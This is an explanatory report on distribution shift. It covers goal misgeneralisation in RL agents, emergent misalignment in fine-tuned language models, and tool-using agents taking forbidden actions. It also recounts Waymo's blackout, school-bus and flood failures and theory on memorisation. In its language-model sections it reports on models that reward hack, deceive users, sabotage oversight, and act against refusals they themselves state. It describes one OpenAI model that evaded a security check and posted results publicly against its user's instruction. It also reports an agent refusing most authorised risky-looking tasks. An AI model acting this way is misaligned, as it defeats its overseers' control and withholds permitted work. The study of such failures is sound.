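A single description of the CoinRun agent's goal can be misleading. Its training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible there. They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it carried on through it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Neither component had learned to value the coin. The actor's behaviour can be described as "move right", but "be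 at the wall" is a better description of the critic's estimates.

There is also evidence that talk of goals can be accurate enough to make predictions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Some learned to find one kind of object, such as a red cross, and others learned to find two kinds in succession. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. They gave every object a score and assumed that

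probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores one point more than B, for instance, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest, correctly identifying the more popular object in 89.7% of cases. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, so this regularity is informative, even if the mazes were very simple.

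The preferences also depended on an agent's training history. Agents still favoured the colour or shape of their first target after training on a second one, and reversing the order of the two targets could change the result. Shape usually mattered more than colour. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, by contrast, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So even a designer who knows that two features are confounded in training can't assume which one an agent will follow.

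It is unclear how often trained systems acquire wrong goals. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. The agent that followed the wrong guide is an exception, since they had not built it to produce the failure.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour in language models

Language models can generalise wrongly from very few examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample conversations about evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. Each sample had exactly two unknown values, which the computer asked for before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The samples fitted both the rule "ask for whatever is unknown" and the rule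 "ask at least one question before answering".

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a much broader effect, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset) using 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

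In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect and also found it in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They tested the models on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so a developer could not rely on obvious errors in the data to reveal the problem.

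The rates vary with the model, the training data and the questions:

- In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the model OLMo 3 7B originally gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time. After training on wrong advice, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. Questions about safety and harm produced the most, but questions about everyday relationships also produced some.
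- In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time on prompts outside those subjects.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the misalignment in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features. They found ten features that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most important was active in text about toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Some reasoning models also produced written reasoning that mentioned a "bad boy persona".

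Models trained on wrong advice about cars suggest a parallel with CoinRun. The advice fits the narrow rule "give bad advice about cars", but it also fits "answer as a malicious character would", and the training data don't distinguish between the two. The parallel is imperfect because the CoinRun agent received correct feedback, while these models learned from bad examples.

The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when Wang and colleagues trained it without any written examples of bad answers, using an automatic grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and contains little information about how a malicious character talks, so the model had probably learned this earlier.

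The effect is also fairly easy to reverse or dilute. Wang and colleagues removed it from a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning the model again on about 200 harmless examples. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary conversations. Only one of the six showed significant misalignment, at 18%, with a margin of 8 points.

More realistic training gave a less dramatic result. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to *reward hack* on real coding tasks, getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the tasks properly. These models were not broadly misaligned, but they were more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight. A test for only openly malicious answers could have missed these behaviours.

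### From refusing in chat to acting with tools

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and most safety tests check whether the models refuse in text. But many models now work as agents that use tools, which are programs that let them search databases, change records or send files. A model that refuses to describe a harmful act may still carry it out if it has the right tool.

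Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated workplaces such as a pharmaceutical company and a law firm. Each model had tools that could reach sensitive data and received requests designed to get it to misuse them. The researchers scored the models' words and actions separately. All six models sometimes refused a request in their reply after carrying out the forbidden action. Even with instructions to check that each action was authorised, the models did this in 219 of roughly 4,500 harmful requests, or about 5%.

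The wording of the instructions had a large effect on whether the models took forbidden actions. Cartagena and Teixeira compared the cautious version with a neutral one and with one that encouraged the use of tools. The share of runs without a forbidden action differed between the best and worst wording by 21 percentage points for the most stable model and 57 for the least stable. Software that blocked forbidden actions reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted those actions just as often.

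The scoring was strict. In four of the six workplaces, any use of a tool that could read sensitive data counted as forbidden, and the score for words depended only on the final reply. A model that opened a record, recognised the problem and declined to share the contents would therefore count as contradicting itself. Opening the record still breaks the rules, but it is less serious than sending the data to somebody.

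Other experiments found similar results. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models identical prompts with and without tools. Violations rose from 0% in chat to as much as 85% with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and also found that refusal in text did not reliably carry over to actions. It counted a failure to carry over only if the model had refused the same request in chat, so that models that rarely refuse anything would not inflate the result.

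Safety training can still affect a model's behaviour once it has tools. According to *ClawSafety* (2026), Plaut (2026) found that safety training in agents persisted through later training for helpfulness. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. An agent that refused everything would block 100% of unauthorised actions, so the 99.5% figure alone can't show that the model recognises what it is allowed to do. *AgentBoundary* separates the effects of apparent risk and permission by varying them independently within the same task.

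### Safety tests and long autonomous work

Safety tests also cover only a sample of situations, with its own distribution. A low failure rate in testing predicts a low rate in use only if the two sets of situations are similar in the ways that affect behaviour, including length. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, regardless of what came before. In a test of 50 steps, it would take at least one such action in 0.5% of runs. In a job of 10,000 steps, the same model would do so in 63% of runs.

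Long runs can also lead to situations that rarely arise in short ones. In a game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters but earned nothing. The researchers trained one agent in games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. When they let it play for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The agent had created the unfamiliar situation itself by destroying the monsters, and a 25-step test would rarely have revealed the problem. An agent trained in games of 100 steps did almost as well over 200 steps as one trained in 200-step games, so training runs don't always need to be as long as the job.

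OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar gap in practice. The company gave some staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case, it published results on a public website though its user had told it to post them only on an internal channel. In another, it evaded a security check while looking for other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

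A wrong goal may not have caused all of these incidents. The public website belonged to a benchmark whose rules told participants to publish there, so the model had conflicting instructions. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. That looks partly like a loss of skill rather than a wrong goal. It is harder to explain in this way why the model evaded the security check, because it wrote in its reasoning that it was taking those steps to get past the check.

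OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and reports that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in use. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can combine to cause harm. When the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and wrote on July 20, 2026 that it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

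OpenAI's account is good evidence that the earlier tests had missed something important, because a company has little reason to invent such a failure. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no failure rates, and the replayed situations came from the same deployment that had prompted the new safeguards, so they could not show how well those safeguards handle different problems.

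In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five things that can change for an agent: where it starts, what it observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the world responds and what earns a reward. In their experiments and in published benchmarks, the ranking of training methods depended on which of these had changed, and no method was best throughout. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested changes in what the agent observes or how its actions are carried out.

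## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

Designers of robotaxis, or driverless taxis, cannot foresee everything the cars will meet on the road. As a safeguard, Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, lets its cars stop and ask a person for help. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and so many Waymo cars requested help at once that the people answering could not keep up. Some cars stayed stopped at intersections while they waited.

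### Remote assistance

When a Waymo car's software is unsure about a situation, it can send a question to a remote worker, who replies with information or advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that these workers don't drive the cars. Only a US-based response team can move a stopped car. The other workers are in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines.

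Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at once. Outsiders can't check how often cars need help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven driverless-vehicle companies answered questions from Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often its remote workers intervene.

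### What happened on December 20

A fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the day in a January 30 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and then cross in turn. In some cases the software also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for an answer.

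Waymo detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon. The main outage began at about 1:09 PM and peaked roughly two hours later, according to CBT News' *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in San Francisco after blackout disruptions*. By Waymo's account, its cars had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 3 PM, Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars remained at dark intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 PM and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. Service resumed the next day in most of the city.

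Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that met the Commission's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals, which fits the remaining 4%. It appears to have confused stops with cars when it states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

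At a public hearing on March 2, 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, said that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one caller had spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

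Carroll said city responders had to move many of the stalled cars, while Waymo knew of only two that they had moved by hand. She also said the trouble began almost as soon as the lights went out, hours earlier than in Waymo's account. Waymo's filing gave a single total for the eleven hours, so it doesn't show when the stops began.

It is also unclear who prompted the suspension. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had contacted Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets. Waymo leaves this request out of its chronology.

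### Why the workers could not keep up

On an ordinary day, cars usually need help for unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out. During the blackout, hundreds of cars encountered the same unusual input, a dark traffic light, within a few hours. Unusual inputs that arrive together like this are *correlated*, and they can overwhelm a fallback that can easily handle them one at a time.

A simplified queue shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 829 cars are on the road at once and 70 workers serve only these cars. Each request takes a worker 30 seconds, and the car stands still until it gets an answer. Let d be the number of minutes a car drives between an answer and its next request.

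If d = 10, a car stands still for half a minute in every 10.5 minutes, so about 5% of the cars, or about 40, are stopped at any moment. With 70 workers, none of these cars has to wait for help. If the cars' requests are independent of one another, the chance that more than 70 cars need help at a given moment is below 1 in 100,000, so the company would appear to have plenty of staff.

Now suppose that a blackout reduces d to 2. With unlimited staff, a car would stand still for half a minute in every 2.5 minutes, so 20% of the cars would be stopped. But 70 workers can answer only 140 requests a minute. They therefore send 140 cars a minute back into traffic, and each drives for two minutes before it stops again, so only 280 cars are moving at any moment. The other 549, or 66%, are stopped. In general, once the workers are fully occupied,

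share of cars stopped = 1 − (requests answered per minute × d) / number of cars.

| Minutes of driving between requests | Workers needed to avoid a queue | Cars stopped, with 70 workers | Average length of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 5% | 30 seconds |
| 6 | 64 | 8% | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 76 | 16% | 55 seconds |
| 3 | 119 | 49% | 2 minutes 55 seconds |
| 2 | 166 | 66% | 3 minutes 55 seconds |

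The queue starts to build when d falls below about 5.4 minutes. Above that point, more frequent requests do little harm. Below it, every extra request lengthens the wait for all the other cars. (The table ignores the short queues that chance bunching would cause near this point.)

Some of the assumptions favour Waymo and others count against it. The 70 workers serve the whole fleet. If the 829 cars had only a proportional share, about 19 workers, a queue would build once each car requested help more often than about every 21 minutes. But the 829 cars were not all in the area at the same time. The two-minute case would also produce about 7,700 long stops between 5 PM and 5:55 PM, far more than the 1,593 that Waymo recorded in eleven hours. The real surge must have been milder, so the 66% is not an estimate of how many cars stood still that evening.

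Fleet growth can cause the same problem even if the cars' software never changes. With 83 cars instead of 829, the two-minute case would need only 17 workers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages, and Waymo was now adapting them to its current scale.

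In real traffic, a stopped car can also block others, which the model leaves out. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If a worker clears the second car in a line, it still can't move until someone clears the first. Smith speculated that companies may also have poor systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many, which could add to the delays caused by the shortage of workers.

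### Waymo's defence and its critics

Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that dark signals did not cause all of the 1,593 stops. Some cars were in heavy traffic or behind another stationary vehicle, and without a manual review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed outside help. These are fair reasons not to treat 1,593 as the number of times a car failed to handle a dark signal. But Waymo doesn't say how many of the crossings followed a long wait, so the 7,000 figure doesn't show how often the cars crossed smoothly.

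Waymo's representative also told the hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. Even if this figure is accurate, it measures only crashes, and the harm on December 20 came mainly from cars obstructing the road. A car that waits at a dark intersection may be less likely to hit anything, but it can still delay an ambulance, which crash statistics don't record.

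Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis might block the roads.

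Waymo's own timeline supports Koopman, because 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. The company told the hearing that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, and that it had not paused service immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. That is a good reason to let riders finish their trips, but Waymo could have done so while refusing new bookings.

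Smith mainly criticises the cars' design. Waymo classifies its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means the car must be able to handle failures and stop safely without a person taking over. Smith argues that if a car pauses in a lane of moving traffic while it waits for advice, in a way a human driver would not, the better label is arguably Level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

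Koopman and Smith propose different remedies that would work together. More workers or an earlier suspension would have shortened the waits, and cars that could pull out of traffic would have made long waits less harmful. Smith also notes that if the power cut had brought down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received remote help. Extra workers would not have helped in that case. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination.

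### Changes after the blackout

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had introduced two technical changes. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information about dark signals and reduces their requests for confirmation. An automatic alert warns the company when these requests suddenly increase. At the hearing, Waymo described a system for prioritising problems and more training for its emergency hotline staff. Its representatives declined to say when it would expand its capacity to respond.

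In the simplified queue, marking a blackout would increase d, the driving time between requests. Raising d from 2 minutes to 6 would cut the share of stopped cars from 66% to 8% without any new staff. However, cars would cross more dark intersections without a person checking, so the change is safe only if the software is already reliable there. Waymo states that it is reliable in most contexts. The alert does not shorten the queue by itself, but it lets managers suspend service earlier.

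These two changes prepare the fleet for another blackout, but other events can still affect many cars at once. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes how Waymo cars got stuck in holiday gridlock on July 4, 2026, and some ran out of battery. By August the company was operating in 15 American cities, and its cars kept meeting situations that they had "no script to handle", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

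GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that the San Francisco mayor's office now considers robotaxis good in ordinary conditions but unreliable in unusual ones. The city has responded by using *geofences*, digital boundaries that the cars must not cross, to keep them away from large events.

### School buses and a wrong answer

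Falling back on remote workers can also fail when there is no queue of requests. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. State law required the car to remain stopped. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

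There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had stopped and sent the relevant question to a person, which is what designers usually want when a system is uncertain. That person, whose job was to prevent mistakes, answered incorrectly.

Earlier school-bus incidents had a different cause, which Waymo explains in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars followed a rule against holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on before it had turned off its signals. The rule had not caused this behaviour before, but the update changed the predictions it received, so Waymo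 had created a distribution shift inside its own system.

Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17, 2025, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

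In November 2026, the regulator opened a query into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, since schools close for the summer and a citation depends on someone noticing and reporting the offence.

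The January incident shows one way violations could continue even if the correction worked as Waymo intended. The correction stopped the software from putting the priority rule above the duty to wait, but it could not correct a remote worker's wrong answer. The regulator has not yet determined what caused the other incidents.

### Floodwater

In the blackout, cars stopped when they could usually have gone on. In April 2026, an empty car made the opposite mistake at a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and continued into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A system therefore needs to respond suitably to an unusual input as well as detect it.

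Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It had not finished a software fix, so it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This is a form of fleet-wide abstention that depends on predicting where the water will be. A Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company paused its service there.

On November 18, 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. This time Waymo cars stopped in the water and blocked intersections, and the company suspended service in the city (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Making cars more cautious about water should keep more of them out of deep floods, but it may also make more of them stop where other drivers can get through. It is unclear whether Waymo's changes after April contributed to the November stops.

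Waymo's robotaxis also had trouble with roadworks again after an attempted fix. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because the software could let them enter closed freeway construction zones, and it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a correction. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, despite corrective action after similar incidents in May. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in all its markets.

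Later in November, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco and nearby areas before more storms were due, to help keep the roads clear for emergency crews, according to NewsBreak's *Waymo pauses robotaxis for major storm*. Pausing early prevents a surge of requests, but riders have to find other transport in bad weather.

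## A wheelchair pushed backwards: rare cases in training data

Waymo could prepare its cars for another blackout because they had already been through one. Developers have less to learn from when the unusual input is one person's way of moving. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, describes such a case in *We Count*, a talk she gave during the COVID-19 pandemic. Her friend propels her wheelchair backwards through intersections, effectively but very erratically. In 2015 Treviranus tested machine learning models that guide automated vehicles at intersections, and she used her friend's way of crossing as a test case. All the models chose to drive on and would have run her friend over.

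The developers told Treviranus to come back when their models had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs. When she repeated the test, the newer models again drove on, with greater confidence than before. She thinks training on the extra data had taught the models that people in wheelchairs move forward.

This is one researcher's recollection. Treviranus names no models or developers and gives no data, so outsiders can't check how the test worked or how much the confidence rose. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes a male friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes himself backwards with his feet. She predicts that machines are unlikely to understand him better than people do, but mentions no test there. She may know two people who travel this way, or she may have changed details for privacy. In *Addressing Disability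 & Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, Moura (2022) retells what appears to be the same test as "anecdotal evidence". Moura's version has one model instead of several, and that model also fails to recognise the woman as a person.

### How more data can strengthen a wrong prediction

The story can't establish how driving software treats wheelchair users, but a simple calculation shows how such a result could come about. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that the next case will be like the previous ones. Suppose that before seeing any wheelchairs, a model treats every possible share of forward movers, from 0 to 100%, as equally plausible. If the true share is p, the chance that n wheelchairs in a row all move forward is p^n. Averaged over all values of p, this comes to 1/(n + 1). For n + 1 wheelchairs in a row it is 1/(n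 + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives

chance that the next wheelchair moves forward = (n + 1) / (n + 2).

After 8 wheelchairs that all moved forward, the estimate is 9/10, or 0.9. After 998 it is 0.999.

The second estimate is better for a wheelchair user picked at random, because nearly all of them move forward. Both estimates are wrong for Treviranus's friend, and the second is further off. Adding her to the data would barely help if the model treats all wheelchair users alike. With 997 forward movers and one backward mover, the estimate falls only from 0.999 to 0.998.

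A self-driving car may stop even when its model confidently predicts that the road will stay clear. Suppose a wheelchair is at the kerb, facing away from the road, so that it will enter the car's path only if it moves backwards. Suppose also that the designers count a collision as 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. The car should then stop whenever the chance of backward movement is above 1 in 10,000. If every wheelchair in the training data moved forward, Laplace's rule puts this chance at 1 in 10 after 8 wheelchairs and 1 in 1,000 after 998, so the car stops in both cases. After more than 9,998, the estimate falls below 1 in 10,000 and the car drives on. The additional data has made the car more dangerous to the person in this wheelchair, even though the model is now more accurate on average.

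Moura notes that real vehicles combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and that some of these sensors may work without a learning algorithm. A car could also measure which way the wheelchair was moving by tracking it for a second or two, though this would help less with someone who starts suddenly or changes direction.

### High confidence far from the training data

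Neural networks can also be confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for a very common type of network. A ReLU network consists of simple units that pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. It therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every category changes in a straight line.

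The proof takes almost any input and multiplies it by a larger and larger number α:

1. Because there are finitely many regions and none of them bends inwards, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
2. In that region every score changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the highest score pulls further and further ahead of the others. (The exception is a region in which two categories have identical slopes, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network.)
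3. The network converts scores into percentages using an exponential function, so the growing gap pushes its confidence towards 100%.

For example, if two categories have scores of 2α and α, the confidence in the first is 1/(1 + e^(−α)). That is 73% when α = 1, 99.3% when α = 5 and 99.995% when α = 10. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs can't catch these cases. A radial basis function network doesn't have this flaw, because it scores an input by its closeness to the training examples, and its percentages even out across the categories far from the data.

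The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so an image can't be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on unfamiliar images. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with a penalty for being confident about random noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. The table shows the average confidence.

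| Images | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

With ten categories, 10% is the lowest possible value. The penalty worked very well on noise without raising the error rate on CIFAR-10, but it made no useful difference on classrooms, which look more like the training photographs. A woman crossing a street backwards in a wheelchair looks far more like an ordinary street scene than like noise, so the theorem probably explains less about Treviranus's test than Laplace's rule does.

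### Feldman's long-tail argument

A model that lumps all wheelchair users together gains almost nothing from a single backward crossing. A model that memorised the crossing might recognise a similar person the next time. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accuracy on data with a long tail depends on memorising single examples. He measures memorisation by training with and without an example:

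memorisation = chance of getting the example right when trained with it − chance when trained without it.

If a network labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it, but only 10% of the time otherwise, its memorisation score is 0.85. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Each category is a mixture of many kinds of case. Photographs of birds, for instance, show different species from different angles in different settings. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare.
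2. A system can't predict reliably on a kind until it has seen at least one example of it.
3. In a training set of n examples, many kinds appear exactly once. If such a kind makes up about 1 in n of all cases, it is likely to turn up again, and memorising the example lowers the future error rate by roughly 1/n. If the kind is far rarer than that, memorising it gains almost nothing.
4. A single example doesn't reveal how common its kind is. To get the benefit from the kinds that will recur, the system has to memorise the others too.
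5. When the distribution has a long tail, the kinds with a frequency near 1 in n add up to a substantial share of all cases. A system that doesn't memorise them loses a lot of accuracy.

Feldman turns this into a lower limit on error:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of one-off examples the system gets wrong.

Here τ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and each one the system gets wrong lowers its accuracy by about 0.47/50,000. If there are ten equally common categories, a system that guesses will get a tenth of them right, so the total loss of accuracy is about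 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points. Even the best possible system would be wrong about 15% of the time, because many kinds don't appear in the training set. Without memorisation the error rate would be about 22%.

A system that memorises rare cases will also memorise some wrong labels. If the only example of a rare kind is mislabelled, the training data contains no correctly labelled example to counter the error.

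The second step is the easiest to dispute. Someone who has seen wheelchairs moving forward and pedestrians walking backwards could probably understand a wheelchair moving backwards. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) builds on Feldman and suggests that systems can combine rare features they have memorised separately. If so, memorisation would help with some kinds of input that never appeared in training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical need for memorisation extends to typical datasets.

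### Removing the memorised photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and gave each network a different random 70% of the training images. For any training image, they could then compare the networks trained on it with those trained without it. This avoided retraining a network without each image in turn, which would have taken millions of training runs.

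There were 1,015 pairs, each with a training image and a test image from the same category, in which the networks had memorised the training image and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those, only one training image had so large an effect.

Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, and retrained. Average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% overall, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 affected test images. Those images accounted for nearly all of the overall drop, so the removed photographs had helped classify a few similar images and little else, as the theory predicts.

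The researchers chose test images that depended on particular training images, so the 27-point fall is not typical of rare images in general. Some of the pairs were near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs, which makes memorisation look more useful than it would be on new data. Feldman and Zhang report that almost all the pairs with an effect above 40 points were of this kind, but that more than 80% of the effects they found were smaller. In most of the pairs with smaller effects, the two images looked very similar but did not come from the same set. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples of each digit, they found only 35 pairs.

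### What pruning removes

If a system handles rare cases by memorising them, anything that limits memorisation should reduce its accuracy most on those cases. One such limit is *differential privacy*, which guarantees that no single person's data can change the trained system much and so prevents the system from memorising that person's case. Feldman cites an experiment on photographs of house numbers in which training with differential privacy lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%.

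Compression may have a similar effect. Engineers compress a trained network so that it fits on a phone or runs faster. *Pruning* sets some weights to zero, and *quantisation* stores the weights with fewer digits. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ImageNet networks at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. They counted the categories whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than average, and the test images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones.

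| Compression | Average accuracy | Categories affected, of 1,000 | Images affected, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Quantisation to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

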